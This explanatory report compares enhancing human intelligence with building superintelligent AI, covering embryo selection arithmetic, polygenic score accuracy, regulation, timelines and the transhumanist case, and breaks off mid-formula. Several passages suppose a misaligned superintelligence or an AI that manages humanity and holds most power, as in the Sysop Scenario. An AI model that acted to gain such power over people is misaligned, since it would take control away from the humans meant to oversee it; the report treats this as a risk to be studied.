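# Enhanced humans or superintelligent AI: which path is safer, and what the transhumanist case assumes

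## The two paths and the three questions they raise

Intelligence greater than any human's could come about in two ways. People could raise their own mental abilities, or their children's, until some of them far surpass anyone alive today, or they could build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) considered both paths, and writers on human enhancement and on the dangers of AI have since argued about which is more likely to come first and which would be safer. Some hope for a future in which enhanced people have no superintelligent AI above them. Others expect AI to come first and to manage what follows, including human enhancement.

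### Terms

Cognitive enhancement means any intervention that raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be. Some authors call it human intelligence amplification. The definition includes drinking a cup of coffee, so an argument about superhuman minds needs a narrower term. Strong enhancement means enhancement large enough to turn an average person into a genius, a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more.

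Sources differ on how large a gain in intelligence counts as strong. They measure gains in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely scores spread around the average, and one standard deviation is 15 points on the usual IQ scale. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a gain weak if it is below one standard deviation and strong if it is above 2.5, or about 37 points. TsviBT (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets a much higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion scores that high. Someone who would otherwise have been average would have to gain 105 points to reach that level.

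Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, and that doing so is on the whole good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote a standard statement of it, *The Transhumanist FAQ*, for the World Transhumanist Association. He gave great weight to individual choice and held that people should respect each other's decisions to seek or refuse enhancement.

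The same document describes posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that they are no longer unambiguously human. Bostrom also applied the word to purely artificial minds. Because this report compares enhanced humans with AI, it needs a narrower definition that excludes such minds. Here, a posthuman is a being that descended or was developed from humans and has capacities far exceeding those of any present human.

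A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It may be an AI or an enhanced human. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition, which leaves open how anyone would make such a mind and whether it would be conscious. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

Speed alone might be enough for one kind of superintelligence. A human mind running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind, since a dog's mind at the same speed might never reach any human insight. By strong superhumanity, he meant a difference in the quality of thought as well as its speed.

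Alignment is the match between what a powerful mind aims at and what the people affected by it would want. Writers mostly apply the word to AI, but the same problem arises with a person so capable that nobody else could stop them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow.

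### The means of enhancement

Drugs and training are the most familiar means of enhancement. Stimulants, better sleep and mental exercises can sharpen attention or memory, though too high a dose of a stimulant does harm. Embryo selection means choosing among embryos by genetic scores that predict traits such as intelligence. Gene editing changes DNA, either in the cells that a child will grow from or in an adult's brain cells. Brain implants use electrodes to connect brain tissue to a computer, to another region of the same brain or, in some proposals, to another person's brain. An upload is a human mind that runs on a computer through whole brain emulation, which copies the structure and working of a particular brain.

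Drugs, selection and editing are separate from AI, since a biological brain still does all the thinking. Implants are harder to classify. Erler and Müller point out that AI programs already interpret the signals that electrodes pick up. A device that also sends back advice might or might not count as enhancing its user. They use a calculator to distinguish tools from enhancements, since it supplies the right answer without making anyone better at arithmetic. An implant that passed on an AI's conclusions would look more like the calculator, while one that improved a person's memory or general reasoning would be an enhancement in the full sense.

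Uploads come closest to being AI. Once a mind is software, its owner can speed it up, copy it and alter its parts, and skull size no longer limits it. TsviBT warns that researchers who only partly succeeded at emulation might produce a major advance in AI instead of a person, and that such a mind could end up with distorted or alien values because its makers would fill in many details by trial and error. Implant research may carry some of the same danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI, raise it in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If scientists began to work out how the brain encodes thoughts, AI developers might use the half-understood findings before anyone could improve a human brain with them.

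### The two paths and the cases between them

In the pure form of the enhancement path, people become more able in steps, perhaps a generation at a time, and never live under a superintelligent AI. Computers may be everywhere, but humans, posthumans and the institutions they run keep final authority. This path requires a technical obstacle or a ban to hold AI back for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement but deny that it could win a race against AI. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the attempt to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but the car would be ready first.

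In AI-led development, AI passes human ability first and then does or directs most further research, including research on enhancing humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described an early, hopeful version of this path. A self-improving AI with benevolent aims, the "Transition Guide", would take humanity through the change, and afterwards every person could keep growing in intelligence and strength of personality without any fixed limit. People on this path may therefore end up as posthuman as people on the other, but later, by means that AI worked out, and in a world where AI already holds most of the power.

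The AI-led path does not require one AI to be in charge. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts "AI monotheism", in which a single system improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than everything else, with "AI polytheism", a world of many competing AIs. Enhanced humans would live alongside quite different AIs in the two cases.

Most proposals mix the paths. Yudkowsky and Soares now put them in sequence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they propose shutting down the development of advanced AI, enhancing a large number of researchers, and giving those researchers years or decades to learn how to build an aligned superintelligence. Limited AI tools might speed up the biological research. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has instead proposed merging people with AI through brain implants, to keep them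 from becoming obsolete as AI improves. Erler and Müller observe that the ambition is much clearer than the details of how this would happen. A person can also simply work with a machine. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

We can place each of these cases by asking which mind could overrule the others at the end of the process. A merger in which the artificial part does nearly all the thinking differs little from AI-led development, whatever the people involved call themselves. A world with many AI tools, none allowed to become more capable than its users, belongs with the enhancement path. The plan in If Anyone Builds It starts on the enhancement path and finishes on the AI path, so its safety depends on both the enhanced researchers and what they eventually build.

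### A short history of the dispute

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had also hoped to find it clearly safer, but could not. A reviewer had remarked that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge thought that because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Transhumanist writers took up both routes in the following decade. Yudkowsky's book-length proposal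 of 2001 put AI first and called that order both likely and desirable. Bostrom's 2003 FAQ treated AI, uploads and the gradual augmentation of biological humans as alternative ways for posthumans to arise. By 2005 much of the argument was about whether people should enhance themselves at all, and Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* answered the opponents of enhancement, whom transhumanists call bioconservatives.

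The revival since 2023 has had a different motive. Transhumanists of the early 2000s had mostly defended enhancement as a good for the person who chose it, but its new advocates wanted it as a way to survive AI. LessWrong's *Intelligence amplification* index of forum posts includes Jed McCaleb's *We have to Upgrade*, from March 2023, and a February 2025 post, *How to Make Superbabies*, drew more than 350 comments on the site. TsviBT argued that nobody now alive can work out how to build a powerful AI that leads to a humane future, but that much more intelligent people might. Yudkowsky had by then given up his preference for building AI first. In November 2025, TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 1* addressed the objection that a larger supply of brilliant people would include more people willing to build dangerous AI, and a second part in January 2026 discussed how amplification could make matters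 worse. Critics outside this circle objected on other grounds. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* charged that fear of AI was being used to disguise eugenics.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about the two paths often conflate three questions, and much of their disagreement comes from treating an answer to one as if it settled the others.

Would enhanced humans be stable and safe on their own? Their society would have to remain stable beyond a few peaceful decades, through rivalry among people far more capable than today's leaders and scientists, and their descendants would have to keep caring about things worth caring about. One threat is competition to enhance. The political scientist Daniel McIntosh argues in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (2010) that states and firms may adopt these technologies out of a rational fear of falling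 behind an adversary. Each one that does so gives its rivals the same reason to adopt them.

The enhancement path could be safer than building superintelligent AI first and still be dangerous. If, to use invented numbers, enhancement carried a one in five chance of catastrophe and AI a one in two chance, enhancement would be much safer than AI but still dangerous. The two risks also affect each other. People with greater abilities might solve alignment, or they might build a misaligned AI sooner, so an estimate of the risk from enhancement has to include what enhanced people would do about AI.

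Another question is whether enhanced humans would need a superintelligent AI to manage them. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought something like this was likely. In what he called the Sysop Scenario, a benevolent AI would act as the operating system of human space and block coercion. Bostrom's idea of a singleton is more general. It is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a human government. Even if enhanced humans would be unstable when left alone, they would not necessarily need an AI, because laws and treaties might be enough to restrain them. It is also possible that nothing would be enough, or that an AI strong enough to keep order would be more dangerous than the disorder.

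A supporter of the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares defend in *If Anyone Builds It* can answer yes when asked whether enhancement first is the safer order, and no when asked whether enhanced humans would be stable indefinitely on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares think it safer to enhance researchers first than to let companies race to superintelligence. But they also call it reasonable to worry that the enhanced researchers might grab power, and they rely on slow enhancement, visibly altruistic candidates and a well-designed institution to prevent it.

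## How much human intelligence could be raised, and how soon

The plan to have enhanced researchers solve alignment requires people who are more able than today's best scientists and who are ready to work before AI overtakes everyone. Embryo selection is the only genetic method parents can already buy. A short formula gives its expected effect on IQ and helps explain why more ambitious methods might raise it much more.

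### What choosing among embryos can add

Embryo selection chooses among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), without changing their DNA. Doctors collect eggs from the ovaries and fertilise them in a laboratory. Some days later an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Software gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people for variants that are more common among those with higher test results. Doctors transfer the embryo with the best score first and keep the others in case it fails to implant.

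Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average benefit in IQ points is:

expected gain = k × 15 × √(v/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variance in IQ (how much people differ) that the score predicts. The formula halves v because siblings' genes vary only half as much as those of unrelated people. So 15 × √(v/2) is the spread of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. The number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average draw is k, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos.

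If the score predicts a tenth of the variance, the spread among embryos is 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points, and the best of ten should gain about 5 points. If it predicts half, the spread is 7.5 points and the gain is about 11.5. The larger gain matches the best-known early estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and assumed a spread of 7.5 points. That spread implies a score that predicts half the variance, which no score has yet come near.

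| Embryos | v = 0.05 | v = 0.10 | v = 0.19 | v = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

The table applies the formula to other cases. Extra embryos help less and less, since each new one has a smaller chance of beating the best so far. Having a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used an approximation and put the ratio at 1.7. Even choosing among a thousand embryos with a score that predicts half the variance would gain less than the 30 points that count as strong enhancement.

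Real patients have far fewer embryos. A typical IVF cycle produces three to eight that could be transferred, with a median of five, and some of these are lost in freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, modelled those losses in two groups of patients. With the best genetic score then available, choosing among ten embryos would in theory add about 3 IQ points, but after the losses the expected gain was 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other.

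Children would also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case in which the score explained 15% of the variance and, combined with the parents' own IQs, accounted for all heritable variation. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below the population average.

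### How accurate the scores are

Scores lose accuracy within families for two reasons. Siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do, which the formula already allows for by halving v. Scores derived from unrelated people also pick up some effects of family background, because variants that happen to be common in well-off families correlate with test results even if they do nothing in the brain. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score cannot help to choose between them. The right v for the formula is the share of variance that the score still explains when researchers compare siblings.

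Polygenic scores can lose much of their accuracy within families. According to UC Davis, the most recent score for educational attainment accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, puts the accuracy of such a score within families at 3.3%. It gives 4.9% for the polygenic IQ scores of its time and, drawing on a large study of siblings, 14% as the most that any score of this type could ever reach. Selecting from ten embryos with a score that explained 14% of the variance would yield 6 IQ points, which is less than the 8 points by which one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart typically differ.

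In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced a model that appears to exceed that ceiling. According to company figures reported in Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, and the highest and lowest of ten embryos should differ by 14.3 IQ points. Nucleus advertised the 14-point difference, but parents would gain only half of that, about 7 points, because without the test they would get an average embryo, not the worst one. The formula gives the same answer for v = 0.19, so the company's estimate is sound if its accuracy figure is correct.

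The 19% figure includes a correction for measurement error. Nucleus tested its score against a 13-question quiz on verbal and numerical reasoning from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The quiz takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice get results that correlate at only about 0.6. Such noise hides part of any real genetic effect, so statisticians divide by the test's reliability to estimate the link with underlying ability. Without a correction of that size, 19% falls to about 12%, which is below the sceptics' ceiling of 14%. Much of the apparent conflict is therefore about whether a corrected result from this quiz represents general intelligence. A rival company's score explains about 16% of the variance on the same quiz among unrelated people and 13% between siblings, or 21% after correction. But the company keeps its scoring weights secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild the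 score to check it.

Better data will probably not raise the gain from embryo selection much. Nucleus estimates that its predictor already captures about 62% of the variance due to common genetic variants. If that figure is on the same scale as its 19%, a perfect predictor of this kind would explain about 31% and add 9 points with ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gave the same upper limit using 2016 data.

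All these numbers apply to people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, an article on regulation, warns that scores predict best in populations like the ones researchers studied. The rival score keeps about two thirds of its effect among African Americans, so the expected gain is about a third smaller.

### Iterated selection and editing

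Selection within one family has diminishing returns because every embryo gets its genes from the same two parents. Shulman and Bostrom described a way around this limit, which they called iterated embryo selection. Technicians would score a batch of embryos, keep the best, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make a new batch. They would repeat the cycle, which might take six months or less, and transfer an embryo to a womb only after the final round. Favourable variants from different donors would gradually accumulate in one genome.

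If each round added 7 points, as one round of ordinary selection with the Nucleus score is meant to, five rounds would add 35 points, enough for strong enhancement. Fifteen rounds would add 105 points, which would lift an average person to TsviBT's target of seven standard deviations above the mean. At six months a round, that would take seven and a half years. This calculation assumes that useful variation never runs out and that the score stays accurate, and neither would be quite true. Each round discards some variants for good. It also reshuffles the DNA, which weakens the link between the markers used in the score and the nearby variants that affect intelligence.

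The method would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce the method's appeal.

Repeated rounds of embryo selection depend on in vitro gametogenesis, the growing of eggs and sperm from other cells. Researchers have done it in mice but not yet reliably in humans. Even a single round would be valuable, because the technique would remove the shortage of eggs and let a couple choose among hundreds of embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* projected gains of one to two standard deviations from choosing among that many. With today's polygenic scores, the formula supports only the lower end of that range.

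Choosing individual chromosomes could do better for the same effort. A typical embryo has some chromosomes with high scores and some with low ones, and these largely cancel out. Picking the better chromosome of each pair before fertilisation would offer much more variation to select from, and the estimated gain in the same analysis was about two standard deviations. But nobody can yet read the DNA of a sperm or egg without destroying it.

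Gene editing would not depend on a lucky combination, but it would require many changes. As an example with invented numbers, if a score with v = 0.19 depended on 10,000 variants, each with two equally common forms and equal effects, changing one copy of one variant would add less than a tenth of an IQ point. A gain of 37 points would need about 400 correct edits in a single embryo. Present methods can make only a few distinct edits at a time, and each edit risks damage elsewhere in the genome.

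Gene editing would also require knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. Embryo selection does not, because the genetic score often relies on markers that have no effect themselves but sit near the causal variants. An embryo selected for such a marker usually carries the causal variant too, whereas editing the marker alone would not change intelligence.

### Why the arithmetic fails beyond the human range

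An average person in the invented example carries about 10,000 unfavourable copies. If their effects simply added up, replacing all of them would raise IQ by about 925 points. That figure is meaningless because the formula was fitted to ordinary people and can't be relied on so far outside their range.

IQ stops meaning much at the extremes because testers set the scale by how rare a score is. On a bell curve, only about eight of the eight billion people alive would score above 190, six standard deviations above average. Millidge mentions IQs in the 300s as something iterated selection could theoretically produce, but no population could include people to compare with someone at that level.

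The genetic evidence has the same limit. Association studies find that the effects of variants roughly add up among people who each carry an ordinary mixture of them, but they cannot show what would happen in someone who carried nearly all of the favourable ones. Some variants might improve the same process, so that a second or third added nothing, and others might do harm in combination. Geneticists do not fully understand the variants even within the normal range. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes an analysis of UK Biobank in which the genetic effects on a child's own cognitive ability were negatively correlated (−0.59) with effects linked to the parents' genes. The essay suggests that this result comes from hidden errors in the data, which would also distort the scores that companies use on embryos.

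Farm animals, on the other hand, provide some evidence that selection can push traits beyond their original range. Breeders have raised growth rates and milk yields far above anything seen in the original herds and flocks, though this has often brought lameness, infertility or heart disease. Even supporters of strong genetic enhancement expect safe gains to level off after a few standard deviations, because too large a brain or too fast a metabolism would damage health.

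Gains of 30 to 50 IQ points are much easier to believe than gains of 100. About one person in 740 already has an IQ above 145, so raising an average embryo's IQ by 45 points would produce a person of a rare kind that is known to be viable. There is no such reassurance for the same gain in a child of two brilliant parents, or for TsviBT's target.

### Where each technique stands in 2026

Companies in the United States sell embryo scoring, and no federal law stops parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence. In *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, CBS News interviewed a woman who had paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, mainly in the hope of having a healthy child.

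Professional bodies are unconvinced. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Freedom Bunker reports that the company planned to appeal. Both bodies can only make recommendations, and Live Science (2026) found no agreed standard of accuracy for embryo scores and little that forces companies to disclose the studies behind them. British rules are stricter and allow clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

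The law is much tougher on heritable editing, which changes DNA that a child will pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for the work. China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime, and Britain also forbids this. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine, commits its members not to alter the genes of future generations. In the United States, successive budget laws since 2015 have barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Iterated selection would face a separate legal obstacle in Britain, where clinics may use only eggs and sperm from a person's ovaries or testes.

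Interest in editing has nevertheless revived. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report on several companies that hope to edit embryos, including a start-up called the Manhattan Project, whose founders say they will edit only to prevent disease. Undark (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where many participants hoped to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. The gathering was organised by the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit co-founded by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT. A company that learned to make many edits safely to prevent disease would have most of what it needed to edit for intelligence, because only the target genes would change.

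Brain implants are in medical trials. They decode brain signals to let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, and regulators treat them as medical devices. No company has shown that an implant raises the general intelligence of a healthy person.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues that implants alone could not let people keep up with AI. The attached computer could grow without limit, but the brain can absorb only so much of its output, and this would limit any decisions that were really the person's own. Kitamura suggests adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would raise the limit but might alter the person's sense of self. The paper is a mathematical sketch with no measurements, and it simply assumes that AI improves exponentially, though the bottleneck would exist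 at almost any rate of progress.

Whole brain emulation is further away, and nobody is close to making an upload. Scientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also does not record how strongly each connection acts or how learning changes it.

### The dispute over time

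Millidge expects genetic enhancement to arrive late this century. He lists five technologies it would need: eggs and sperm grown from other cells, artificial wombs, cheap and reliable sequencing of embryos, much larger genetic studies, and editing at many sites in the genome. He estimates that it will take 15 to 30 years for all five to be ready for wide use. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and some years more to solve the problems they were meant to solve. The total is 40 to 50 years or more, even with a determined effort.

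Benson-Tilsen thinks the first stage could be much shorter. He considers it plausible that, with something like $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could have strong genetic enhancement technically working within 5 to 10 years. They would combine lab-grown eggs and sperm with repeated editing, repeated selection or the choice of chromosomes. He acknowledges that the children would still have to grow up and that parents and regulators would be slow to accept the method.

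Millidge is forecasting an industry, while Benson-Tilsen is forecasting the first births, which would not need artificial wombs. Millidge calculates that at $100,000 a child, a trillion dollars a year (about what companies spend on data centres) would pay for ten million enhanced births annually. If funding arrived in 2027 and Benson-Tilsen's estimate were right, the first strongly enhanced children would be born between 2032 and 2037. A commenter on his forum post *New cause area* estimates that it takes 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, so these children would start work between about 2052 and 2062. Millidge's estimate, counted from 2026, gives a range of 2066 to 2076. Both schedules include a childhood, so they differ by only about fourteen years.

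One generation may not be enough. A commenter on LessWrong guessed 50 years, reasoning that doctors would first make small changes and watch those children reach adulthood before trying larger ones. Benson-Tilsen replies to this kind of worry that billions of living people already provide the experiment, since their DNA and test results show what the variants do, and that researchers can test the laboratory techniques on animals. His answer works well for variants in ordinary combinations, but it does not cover the long-term health of people who began as lab-grown eggs or had hundreds of edits to their DNA. A cautious regulator might well insist on waiting for that evidence.

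Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would be faster without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. There is no strong reason to expect any known method to work, the adult brain is less adaptable than a child's, and each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take years of research. Animal testing is little help, because researchers have no good way to measure in mice the kind of intelligence they want to raise in people.

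AI is advancing on a shorter timescale. By late 2026 the strongest models produce new results in mathematics, write much of the code at the companies that build them and take a growing part in AI research. Millidge calls 2035 a late date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The LessWrong commenter with the 50-year guess expects AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that, which puts superintelligence between about 2032 and 2056. Another forecaster on the site thinks models of about 2031 will probably be able to start building their own successors, though slowly at first. Only the latest of these dates are as late as Benson-Tilsen's earliest dates for enhanced researchers.

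Benson-Tilsen answers that such forecasts are too confident. He thinks it unreasonable to put the chance of AGI within 15 years above 80%. In his view, today's models get most of their skill from human examples, still need far more examples than people do, and are weak at forming good new concepts. If so, rapidly rising test scores don't necessarily mean that researchers have found the main ingredients of general intelligence. This argument is harder to accept now that models have produced proofs no human had found, which are hard to explain as copying even if the models reach them much less efficiently than a mathematician would.

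He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AI will probably come first. Suppose AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year, and that enhanced people would remove the danger if they were ready in time. The benefit of having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 is the chance that AGI arrives between those dates:

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

If the chance of AGI arriving is 5% a year, risk falls by about 5 percentage points, and at 10% a year it falls by about 1 point. *New cause area* cites a reduction of about that size as a good reason to invest. But the benefit shrinks quickly if AGI is likelier than that. At 20% a year, which would still leave a one in three chance of no AGI within five years, the reduction is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

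A long halt to AI development would lower h and make the argument hold again, which is why most supporters of enhancement also want a halt. Faster biological research would help less, because even if AI tools perfected every genetic technique in 2027, the first children to benefit would not turn 20 until about 2047.

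## The transhumanist case for enhancement and its assumptions

Even if enhanced people were ready before superintelligent AI, their society might not be good to live in, or safe. Transhumanist writers argued in the early 2000s that it could be both. Much of their case appears in Bostrom's 2003 FAQ, in *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) and in *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), whose author, Max More, uses "extropy" for a system's intelligence, order and drive to improve. None of them presents a formal argument, but together they rely on five premises:

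1. Greater capacities are good for the people who have them.
2. Individuals should decide for themselves which enhancements to use.
3. When many people choose freely, the result is a good society.
4. Enhanced people remain continuous with us, both in identity and in what they value.
5. Humanity can survive the transition.

The claims that greater capacities are good and that individuals should choose are moral. The claims about society and survival are predictions that events could prove wrong. The claim about continuity depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers dispute, and partly on what enhanced people will care about, which is a question of fact.

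Someone can accept transhumanism's moral claims while rejecting its predictions. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, argues that we can have a moral duty to pursue enhancement even if historical progress is an illusion and the future is likely to go badly.

### Why greater capacities might be good

Bostrom argues that people may be unable to imagine most of the ways a mind could live, just as a chimpanzee cannot grasp human philosophy or the subtleties of human society. Some of those ways might be extremely valuable, so he makes the opportunity to explore them the core transhumanist value, ahead of any particular improvement.

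Bostrom argues that posthuman ways of life could be good for us now, even though we lack the faculties to appreciate them. He is responding to the objection that posthuman values would be foreign to us, so we have no reason to want them. His argument uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. By that standard, music may already be a value for someone who has been deaf from birth.

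But getting acquainted with such a life might require becoming posthuman, and a person changed that much might approve of the result only because of the change. A drug could likewise make people approve of being sedated. Lewis's requirement that people think clearly rules out the sedative, but nobody can say in advance which deep changes to a mind would improve its judgement and which would simply replace it.

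The philosopher Nicholas Agar rejects the premise for large changes. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of the argument, defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that the value of experiences is relative to a species, which gives people a strong reason to remain human. He and Bostrom disagree about whether the judgement that counts is that of the people we are or the people we might become. Agar's objection applies to becoming posthuman, but it has little force against raising an average person's IQ to 145, since people with that IQ already live recognisably human lives.

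Bostrom also considers whether an enhanced person would still be the same person. He thinks adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them does. Gaining abilities, like getting a good education, would not easily end the existence of someone who kept their most important memories, activities and feelings. He concedes that a person who became a radically different kind of being might not be the same person as before, but suggests that some people might accept this if enough of what they cared about survived.

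Preserving identity matters less if enhancement begins with embryos, since those children have no earlier self to lose. The values they develop still matter a great deal, and people enhanced later in life may keep their memories without keeping their values.

### The freedom to choose

Bostrom argues in his FAQ that competent adults are usually the best judges of what is good for them, so they should be free to choose whether to extend their abilities. He also points to the record of government attempts to breed or mould better people, including the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism. Max More is stricter, holding that people must be free to weigh the risks of experimenting on themselves and that nobody may coerce an adult of sound mind except in self-protection.

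This argument fits a person who takes a drug or gets an implant, but not embryo selection or editing, where parents choose and the child lives with the result. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* argues that parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their children too. The FAQ allows for legal intervention in extreme cases, such as a genetic change that would clearly harm the child or drastically narrow its options. The parents' right needs a separate defence, because the child may not share their judgement.

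In 2003 Bostrom considered the gap unimportant because he thought inherited genetic enhancement would need at least forty or fifty years to produce a significant number of enhanced adults, and that faster methods, such as uploading or gene therapy for adults, would probably overtake it. Those methods have progressed much less than he hoped. The most credible route to strong enhancement is now genetic selection, which the people it enhanced would not have chosen for themselves.

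### The reversal test

Many people fear that even medically safe enhancement would make the world worse, because more intelligent people would compete harder, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) suggests that some of this opposition comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. It cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. In each group, about 60% preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

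Their test is to ask people who think that raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Almost all of them say no. They must then believe that society is better off at the present level than slightly above or below it. Most levels are not better than those on both sides of them, so these objectors need to explain why the present one is. If they can't, bias is the more likely explanation for their view.

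The test does not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would fit less well, so Bostrom and Ord accept that the present height could be best. They also accept that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test. Sandel opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits, but he seems to think parents already have too much, and so would welcome a reduction.

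Natural selection has had ample time to tune the size of the heart relative to the body, so evolution is a good reason to think that size is already the best one. Bostrom and Ord argue that the same reasoning doesn't carry over to intelligence, because conditions have changed. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Modern life also rewards abstract reasoning far more than life on the savanna did. And evolution selects for leaving descendants, which is different from living well.

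They add a second version, the double reversal test, which imagines that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offset it with a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before. Surely people shouldn't put poison back in the water to keep their intelligence where it is. But a world with the therapy and without the poison is the same as one in which people simply enhanced themselves, so enhancement should be good too.

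The story is persuasive partly because poisoning people is wrong whatever it does to their intelligence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that acting may differ morally from allowing something to happen, and they limit their conclusion to consequences. Readers may still be reluctant to poison the water because the act is wrong, and in that case their reluctance is little evidence about whether a more intelligent population would be better off.

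### Existential risk in three lines

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen applies the reversal test to human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and he doesn't find it very plausible that the present level is the safest. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He calls this a three-line proof but adds that it is not really a proof.

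The opening line is more doubtful as a claim about extinction than as a claim about welfare. As Bostrom notes in his FAQ, humanity itself creates the gravest risks of the coming decades. A species that had never been capable of advanced physics or computer science could not defend itself against an asteroid, but it also could not build a misaligned superintelligence. Someone who thinks such a species would last longer can pass the test by answering that less intelligence would have been safer.

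Benson-Tilsen can reply that the choice is about what to do now. The weapons and data centres already exist, and lowering intelligence would leave a less able population to manage them. That is a good reason not to lower it, but it does not show that raising it would help, because more able people would speed up both the dangerous research and the search for protection.

Suppose that each year there is a chance *a* that someone builds a misaligned superintelligence and a chance *s* that people find a lasting way to prevent it. If both are small and stay constant, the chance that the disaster comes first is roughly:

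a / (a + s)

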